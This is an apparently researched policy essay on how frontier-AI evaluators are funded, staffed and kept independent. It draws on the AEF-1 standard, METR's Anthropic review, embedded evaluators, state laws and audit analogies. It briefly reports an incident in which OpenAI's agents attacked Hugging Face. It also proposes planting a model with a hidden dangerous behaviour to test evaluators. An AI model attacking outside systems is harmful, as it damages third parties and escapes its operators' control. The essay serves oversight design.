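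METR's model works better when an evaluator has to publish a verdict that the company will dislike, because the company is not paying for the evaluation. Readers also do not have to wonder whether the prospect of another contract influenced the verdict. The model's weakness is that the amount of evaluation depends on how much donors give, and donors may have opinions or investments of their own. The donation rule on METR's website covers employees of frontier AI companies but does not mention their investors. It would therefore stop an engineer from giving $5,000 but apparently allow a shareholder with far more to gain from a company's success to give $5 million.

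There is also a good case for Apollo's fees. Companies that create a risk should arguably pay to have it examined, and fees can grow with demand for evaluations in a way that donations may not. Apollo describes charging as part of building an evaluation industry like larger, established ones, and says it may be open to other mechanisms once the field matures. However, its recusal rule covers only individuals' finances. Apollo cannot recuse its whole staff, who all have some interest in keeping a client whose fees fund their wages.

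Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses a third option, separating the payer from the evaluator. Until such a scheme exists, donations seem better for a few investigations of great public importance, and fees for the larger volume of routine testing before release. SecureBio already does some of each, asking some for-profit firms to cover its costs and taking no money for other engagements, and it discloses which applied.

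### What the AEF-1 standard requires

Evaluators have written a common standard for themselves, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of a dozen organisations that the non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. SecureBio, which helped to write it, groups the requirements under access and resources, conflicts of interest, freedom to choose and interpret tests, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information.

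The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes or describes the clauses that bear on ties:

| Clause | Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Control | The company under review "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" |
| 2.4 | Disclosure | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |
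| 2.4(3) | Shares | The evaluator must disclose a stake that a competitor of the company holds in it |
| 2.4(5) | Employment | The evaluator must state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor |

The clause on control is the strictest, since it excludes any evaluator that the company controls. But it does not cover payments that give the company no control. An evaluator with three clients that pay equal amounts could satisfy the clause while getting a third of its income from the company under review.

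The other three clauses deal with disclosure. An evaluator with a tie can still comply by reporting it. This is a defensible choice in a small field, and it is roughly what the National Academies do when they can't avoid a conflict. Readers then have to decide how much weight to give a report, which they can do only if the disclosures are complete.

The employment question is the weakest part of the standard because it covers only jobs held at the time of the evaluation. An engineer who left OpenAI on Friday and started testing its models on Monday could truthfully answer no. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, counts such jobs for three years after they end.

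The Forum's clause 2.4 is much broader than the questions beneath it. Its general duty to report potential conflicts plainly covers a recent job or a pending offer, but an evaluator could answer every question on the checklist accurately without disclosing either.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), Bak-Coleman examines the people and money behind the Forum's members. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who heads the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a donor organisation whose pooled funds also support METR.

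People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and, in his second article on 3 December, complained that the standard ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest. He counted about a third of the standard's 39 references as the members' own work. He illustrated its gaps with a story about two rag dolls, Ann and Andy, who start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives his shares to Ann, sets up an evaluator funded by their father's charity, and evaluates the company while Ann is offering him a job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

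His real cases are less extreme:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI, credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure, but Bak-Coleman did not find his recent job in the report's AEF-1 checklist.
- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its published account of GPT-4o's safety. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
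- One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" under simultaneous employment.
- OpenAI announced the company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic, its competitor, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025.

These cases show that the employment question does not cover ties that other fields routinely count, but none shows that anyone changed a finding. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the 48 months before submission, but journals mostly use such rules to require disclosure, not to exclude authors. By that standard, Cunningham could have worked on the report, but METR should have put his old job beside his name.

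The job talks are more serious, because they involve a future benefit that the company could still withdraw. An FDA reviewer or an EMA expert in that position would have to stand aside. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. It deserves credit for that, but recusing the evaluator would have been better. METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, requires staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders surely would, unless the evaluator's part in the work was trivial.

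The Goodfire case is harder to judge. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the clause on control would not prevent the appointment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An evaluator in which a rival has invested might be too harsh, and OpenAI accepted that risk when it made the appointment. Less obviously, the evaluator might be too lenient on questions where OpenAI's and Anthropic's interests coincide. The two main American associations of heart specialists have a rule that would suit this case. They count a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant, and let the person who has it join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

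Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He expects the reply that the donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former company staff have sold theirs. Selling the shares is a good answer, but transferring them to a charity is only a partial one. The donor can no longer spend the money, but the charity will have more to give away if the shares rise, and some of its grants may go to evaluators.

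His broadest claim is that the whole network lacks independence, whatever its individual members do. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for environmental inspectors. The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, but a diagram of connections can't show how strong each one is. He compiled his with extensive help from AI and invited readers to report mistakes. He also has a firm opinion of his own, dismissing predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". Many of the donors and evaluators he criticises take such predictions seriously. Advisory bodies would call that a bias, but it would tend to make evaluators alarmist about AI companies rather than lenient.

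The Forum could easily fill the gaps in the checklist. It could extend the employment question to jobs and paid consulting within the past three years, and add questions on talks about future jobs, close relatives' shares, and major donors' stakes in the company or its rivals. An evaluator might need an afternoon to collect the answers from its staff and longer to get them from its donors.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

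METR had already criticised Anthropic in public before the assessment that Bak-Coleman mentions. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research might accelerate substantially.

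According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report.

Anthropic gave METR much more access a few months later. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated whether AI was speeding up the company's research. If models help to build better models, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could see, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, surveys of staff, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews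 with key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics.

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR also depended, less visibly, on two Anthropic researchers who spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for it and giving feedback. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. It could hardly have managed without such help, but people tend to adopt the assumptions of whoever explains the data to them. A short published account of which analyses METR ran itself would help readers allow for this.

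METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

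METR's access to unreleased Anthropic models changed the result. The acceleration given in Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7 times. METR's figure from the same kind of benchmark index was 1.9, because it included the newer, unreleased models.

METR was also careful with dramatic evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. It had criticised Anthropic in May for relying too much on a staff survey, so it at least applied the same standard to evidence that supported its own finding.

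The public has seen only part of the evidence for that finding. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but it warned that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

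Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but a company could use it to withhold almost anything interesting about its research. A government office with secure premises could read the full report without disclosing those details, and thezvi supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

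METR's assessment was not entirely reassuring. METR found no convincing evidence that anything would hold back further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. After comparing the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August, along with other internal data, it said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out that criticism.

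Even so, an alarming conclusion does not prove that an evaluator is independent. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could have been the largest such sale ever, and investors may be glad to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. METR's donors may also be more willing to fund work on a danger that seems close. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is better evidence of its honesty. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that team members still disagreed about some of the result.

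It is also mildly encouraging that Anthropic let METR see far more in August, after METR had published a critical review in May. One case can't show that companies generally tolerate criticism, especially since Anthropic was under public pressure to accept outside scrutiny. Outsiders would also seldom hear about an evaluator losing its access after a harsh report, because the evaluator might have nothing further to publish.

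### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside a company instead of a few days with a finished model. The idea gained support quickly in September 2026. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea soon afterwards.

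On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators on at least these terms:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
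- Evaluators should be able to talk to the company's board without a filter and publish their findings. The company may redact only to protect certain critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and within a time limit.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, whose funding should survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

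Many of the signatories lead organisations that might get this work, so the letter partly sets out the terms on which they would like to be hired. The terms are still good, and in places stricter than AEF-1. Accenture would seem to fail the first term because of its other business with Anthropic. The redaction rule is less demanding than it looks, because Anthropic could have defended most of its deletions from METR's report as protecting intellectual property or public safety. The rule would work better if someone other than the company decided what qualifies.

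The White House then added its support but made nothing compulsory. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. They promised, among other things, to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. CNBC noted that the accord did not specify how to fund evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to. A signatory could therefore meet this commitment by hiring a friendly consultancy for a short review.

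Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more substantial. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work.

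These terms are considerably better than those of the assessment METR published three weeks later, though McCandlish stressed that it was a separate project begun well before the pledge. The embedded team's first report on a sensitive subject will be a good test of the new terms, because "certain details" could cover very little, or most of what matters.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to see its problems as the managers do, as some nursing-home inspectors did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to reduce this risk. But rotation requires spare people, and placing six evaluators at each of five companies would already take 30, nearly METR's whole staff. A small field will probably have to rotate whole organisations between companies, which would at least produce a second opinion on each company. The paper also warns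 that too much company control over evaluators' access, notes or records can undermine an assessment.

Evaluators also rely on ordinary employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI in October made that harder. The company dismissed three people for what its spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators, CNBC reported. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

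OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors, that close work with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work, and that it was finalising contracts. In November, it announced the first phase of these assessments, with Goodfire among the assessors.

The public evidence does not show who was right, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator an internal document may break a confidentiality rule and also help the evaluator do its job. Companies have good reasons for such rules, since an outsider could leak or lose a secret document. But if staff can't tell which conversations are safe, most will sensibly say nothing, and the evaluator will learn only what managers choose to show it.

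The signatories of the September letter asked for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", but they proposed protecting only evaluators from retaliation, not the employees who talk to them. Anyone drafting a contract for an embedded evaluator should close that gap. The contract could list what employees may discuss without permission and how to share documents securely, and bar the company from disciplining anyone who follows those rules. The company should then send the list to all its staff, because a junior engineer who notices something odd in a test is unlikely to read the contract.

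## Protecting decisions when most experts have ties

An expert body in a small field may consist mostly of people who have worked for the companies it reviews. Better disclosure won't change that, but the body can divide the work so that nobody with a tie controls the outcome. Six safeguards help, though each leaves the body with some dependence on experts who have ties.

| Safeguard | Dependency it removes | Dependency it leaves |
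|---|---|---|
| Experts with ties give evidence but do not vote | The decision no longer rests on votes from people the company pays | Voters may understand the product only through those experts |
| One group tests and another decides | The testers have no say in whether a result is good enough | The deciders see only what the testers chose to test |
| A public body chooses and pays the evaluator | The company can't dismiss an evaluator or withhold its fee | The company still controls access, and officials control the next contract |
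| Evaluators rotate between companies | No evaluator relies on one company for years | Any of the companies could be a future employer |
| A second team repeats a sample of the work | Readers need not trust a single evaluator | Both teams may make the same mistakes |
| The body publishes its methods and dissents | Outsiders need not rely on the majority's summary | Somebody competent must read them, and the company may redact them |

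Under EMA's rule, expert witnesses answer questions and leave before the committee deliberates. A body that copies this rule should put the same written questions to two witnesses with ties to different companies. If the witnesses disagree about whether users can bypass a safety filter, the voting members know what to test next. Agreement doesn't necessarily mean the witnesses are right, because both companies may want the same answer.

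Separating testing from decision-making takes little extra work. An evaluator who finds that a model completes 12% of a set of hacking tasks should report that figure and let others judge whether it is tolerable, preferably against a limit they set before seeing the result. The people deciding also need the power to order more tests, in case the evaluator skipped an awkward one.

The best evidence on the other safeguards comes from factories, where economists tested several of them together.

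### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must file an environmental audit every year, and since 1996 they have hired and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that were strict on paper: audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could bar auditors for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

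The researchers worked with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.
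- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, and found widespread false reporting. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. About 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

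The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. At the reformed plants, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with only 14% of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. This is encouraging for a small field because it shows that people already in it can become more honest when someone else hires, pays and checks them.

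Pollution from the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Penalties probably explain this pattern, since the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for exceeding a limit by less than half, but did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The average fall also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

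The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at every plant in the new system at the same time. The parts also probably depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients, even if a checker occasionally caught it.

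Gujarat had already required rotation and professional qualifications under the old system, and they had not been enough by themselves. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

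Central payment carries over most easily, provided it covers computing as well as wages. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR also worked with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A public fund could have bought the credits, and should also pay for another company's model to check the analysis.

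Random assignment is harder in a small field. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. An AI regulator might find only four teams able to test for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. If one has a tie to the company under review, three remain, and the company can stay on friendly terms with all of them. Random assignment still prevents it from choosing the most lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need a lot of time to learn a client's affairs, which probably applies to evaluators who work inside AI companies.

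The greatest difficulty is measurement. A technician can return to the same chimney with the same instrument, and if the two readings differ widely, something is wrong. But an evaluator's estimate of what a model can do depends on the instructions, tools and time the model is given, so two honest teams may reach different answers. A bonus for matching the second team's result would encourage both teams to run the most familiar tests and discourage them from trying new ones.

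A regulator could instead make narrower checks. A second team can re-score saved records of a model's answers without the company's help, or rerun the same test on the same version of the model. These checks would catch invented results and careless scoring, but not a badly chosen test.

The regulator could test whether evaluators notice what matters by commissioning a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour, mixing it in with the others and seeing who finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar scheme from economic theory, in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes the thing being monitored. They did not need it for pollution, but it would suit AI well because the regulator would know what the evaluators should find. The regulator would have to keep the planted flaw secret from them, which could be difficult if a handful of people do all the work.

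Random checks can easily miss an evaluator who falsifies only one or two results. If each result has a one in five chance of being repeated, as in Gujarat, checkers have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten false results, but only a 20% chance of repeating a single false one. Since an AI review may depend on one or two findings, the second team should repeat every decisive result and a random sample of the rest.

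Honest reports also need consequences. Factories cleaned up where the regulator was likely to punish them, but nobody has a legal duty to act on the findings of the American government's AI centre. Publicity may partly make up for this, though a company can tolerate bad publicity more easily than a penalty such as having its power disconnected.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own employees as inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. They work at the plant every day and can normally stay at one site for no more than seven years. Federal rules require the owner to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. The owner's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

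The nuclear inspectors have access similar to that of the METR staff working inside Anthropic, but they have it by law, so a plant's owner can't withdraw it after a critical report. The industry pays for most of the commission's work through compulsory fees, and no plant can choose a different inspector or refuse to pay because of a bad result.

Inspectors who are public employees don't depend on the plant's owner, but their agency can still be swayed by concern for the industry. The commission let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a shutdown for inspection. The inspection, in 2002, led workers to discover that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs. Senior officials made that decision at headquarters,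 so neither rotating inspectors nor paying them from public funds could have prevented it.

Frontier AI companies are few enough for a government to copy this system. Placing two evaluators at each of five companies would take only ten people, though they would need specialists elsewhere to consult. A seven-year posting would be too long in a field that changes this quickly. Two years might be enough for an evaluator to learn a company's systems without growing too close to its managers.

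### Delegated certification at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let qualified people in industry do some of its certification work. Boeing employees made many of the findings that the company's 737 MAX met federal rules. They knew the design far better than most officials could, and the agency did not have enough engineers to do all the work itself.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A congressional investigation found that the FAA had not fully understood the software, partly because Boeing had withheld important information. It also found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns.

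These employees had conflicting duties every day. A Boeing engineer who reported a problem could annoy the people who set her salary. A nuclear inspector may also annoy a plant's managers by reporting a problem, but they don't set the inspector's pay. Delegation also left the agency with less knowledge of its own, so officials found it harder to tell when to question a finding.

Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it and assign them agency advisers, and Boeing's managers may not interfere with their work. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

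In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing's staff and the agency's inspectors alternating weeks. This makes it possible to compare how many faults each group finds. If the agency's inspectors keep finding more, someone should ask why.

An AI regulator will be tempted to delegate for the same reasons. It could reasonably let company staff run standard tests and hand over the complete records, but it should not let them decide whether an unfamiliar ability is dangerous. It also needs a few people of its own who can repeat a test, or it will be unable to tell when the delegation has failed.

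### Proposals for choosing and paying AI evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit AI auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opt in would pay a fee to support the system. This comes close to the Gujarat design, because companies would no longer pick their own auditors.

The scheme's main weakness is that the fee is voluntary, so a company could leave after a harsh audit. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a factory for failing to file an audit, yet about three in ten plants in the trial filed none in a given year, and some of those claimed to be exempt. A voluntary scheme for AI would probably lose the companies that most needed an audit.

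A federal clearinghouse could also come under political pressure, as the American AI centre has. The Federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is one reason it wants private auditors to do the work. But an official who assigns the auditors can favour a company by choosing a lenient auditor. Choosing auditors by public draw from a published list would make that much harder.

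*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and assign them to a different company after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million.

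Even at the lower figure, five companies would provide $50 million a year. By the earlier estimate, evaluation work under a law like the Massachusetts bill would need 50 people, who would cost about $23 million at the rate in AVERI's budget. The fund could cover that cost twice over, but it would still have to recruit the people. The companies could stop contributing, and Koivula and Tlaie would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A compulsory levy would be safer, with a reserve large enough to finish any evaluation already under way.

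### The new state laws

California and Illinois have gone ahead with laws that leave the choice of auditor to the company.

| Law | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Duty to hire one |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The company | The company may pay | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | Yes, once a year for the largest developers |

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The companies they assess may pay them "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but an organization could still favor a company in the hope of another contract, which was the problem in Gujarat.

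The law also requires the agency to consider whether an organisation has any "operational or management dependence" on the company. The agency could read this narrowly, as a ban on shared managers, or broadly enough to cover an evaluator that can't work without the company's free credits. It should state in its criteria which reading it uses, because the broad one could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators unless someone else pays for their computing.

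Other parts of the law are more useful than they look. A designated organisation must report each year on funding changes that bear on its independence. If it redacts the documents it submits, it must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. This is a good use of people with ties, because they can explain what is feasible while the agency writes the criteria.

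An early version of the bill would have given developers a stronger incentive to seek a lenient evaluator. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer whose model was certified would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care if sued over harm the model caused. A later version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a new state commission write the audit standards. The final law drops both ideas. Under it, a court may consider an audit that followed the agency's standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

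California's companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 before selling or conducting the audits it covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. If this law had applied, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to stop the talks or leave the work.

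But the auditor could start those talks the day after finishing. Earlier versions barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest contains neither period. It refers to any interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence. A strict official could apply that to a recent job, but a 12-month limit would be much easier for an auditor to interpret when deciding whether to accept an assignment.

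Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SB 315 requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. The developer pays the auditor a fee that does not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The audits begin in January 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). A compliance audit tests whether a company has met its legal duties, not whether its model is safe.

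The developer must also keep every unredacted audit report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026). An investigator could then compare what the auditor wrote with what the public saw. DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license the auditors but leave developers to hire them.

All these laws mainly regulate the auditor's conduct and qualifications, which was not enough in Gujarat. The AI market differs because a well-known evaluator has a reputation to lose and journalists read its reports. A state could still improve its law cheaply by drawing each company's auditor at random from the register and sending a second team to repeat part of the work.

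### A twelve-person review body with four untied members

Imagine a government that wants a twelve-person body to advise on whether frontier models are safe to release. Its rule bars from voting anyone who has worked or consulted for a frontier AI company, held shares in one or received research money from one in the past three years, or who is discussing future work with one. Only four competent candidates pass. Of the other eight, three have ties to Company A, whose model is first for review, and five have ties only to its rivals.

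| People | Role in the review of Company A |
|---|---|
| Four without ties | Set the questions and limits, hear the evidence, vote and write the decision |
| Three with ties to Company A | Give written and oral evidence, then leave before deliberation |
| Three with ties only to rivals | Repeat the decisive results and a fifth of the others, without seeing the first scores |
| Two others with ties only to rivals | Give evidence on weaknesses in the company's case, then leave |

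A separate evaluator runs the original tests. The government picks this evaluator at random from the qualified teams with no tie to Company A and pays it from a compulsory levy on all the companies. The law guarantees the evaluator access to the model. When the body reviews another company, the eight people with ties change roles accordingly.

The checkers may be too harsh on a rival. To limit this, they receive the saved test records without the model's name, although an expert may still guess it. The voters also see both sets of scores, and the checkers do not recommend a decision.

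Three of the four voters must agree before the body recommends release. To see the drawbacks of this rule, suppose that each voter without ties has a 70% chance of judging a model correctly, and that a tie makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to vote for release, whether or not the model is safe. These figures are invented, and the members vote independently except in the second row of the table.

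| Who votes | Chance of clearing an unsafe model | Chance of clearing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve, with seven votes needed | 10.5% | 96.1% |
| All twelve, but the eight with ties vote together | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Four without ties, with three votes needed | 8.4% | 65.2% |
| The same four, each 85% likely to be right | 1.2% | 89.0% |

If everyone votes independently, the full body is only slightly more likely than the four to clear an unsafe model, and much less likely to hold up a safe one, because the extra opinions matter more than a mild bias.

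The case for excluding people with ties is much stronger if they tend to vote together, as they might when all the companies want the same answer. The eight with ties can then clear an unsafe model by themselves. Nobody can know in advance how often this will happen, so a government that excludes them accepts certain drawbacks, including delays to some safe models, in exchange for protection against a possible bloc.

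The last row shows why the other eight are still worth having. If their evidence and checks raise each voter's chance of being right from 70% to 85%, four people can make good decisions. Better evidence would help the full body too, but if it cut the eight's chance of wrongly voting for release from 40% to 25%, the eight, voting as a bloc, would still approve a quarter of unsafe models.

When the four voters split two to two, the body should name the question that divides them and order another test. It should publish the vote, the methods and any dissent, including any complaint from a witness that the voters misunderstood the evidence. People without company ties can still have strong opinions about AI, and a witness's well-argued complaint may be the best protection against a mistake all four share.

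Losing a voter would cause more trouble. If one starts job talks with a company, the three-vote rule requires all three remaining voters to agree. Even if each is right 85% of the time, they would clear a safe model only 61% of the time. The body should therefore train two reserves from the start, perhaps from aviation safety or computer security, and let them attend without voting. Until they are ready, it can rotate only its checkers and witnesses.

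An office outside the body, such as the national auditor, should look for signs of failure each year:

- The first scores favour the company too often. If the two teams disagree on eight results and the first was kinder to the company on at least seven, chance is an unlikely explanation. It would happen about 3.5% of the time if errors were equally likely in either direction.
- Evaluators miss flaws that the government planted.
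- A released model does something that the body had judged it unable to do. One surprise may be bad luck, so the voters should record how confident they were in each judgment.
- The body reaches a decision although the company refused a test that the voters had asked for.
- The final report adopts the company's explanation of a disputed result without any test of the alternative.
- A former voter joins a company the body reviewed, and the records show that they had been gentler with it than their colleagues were.

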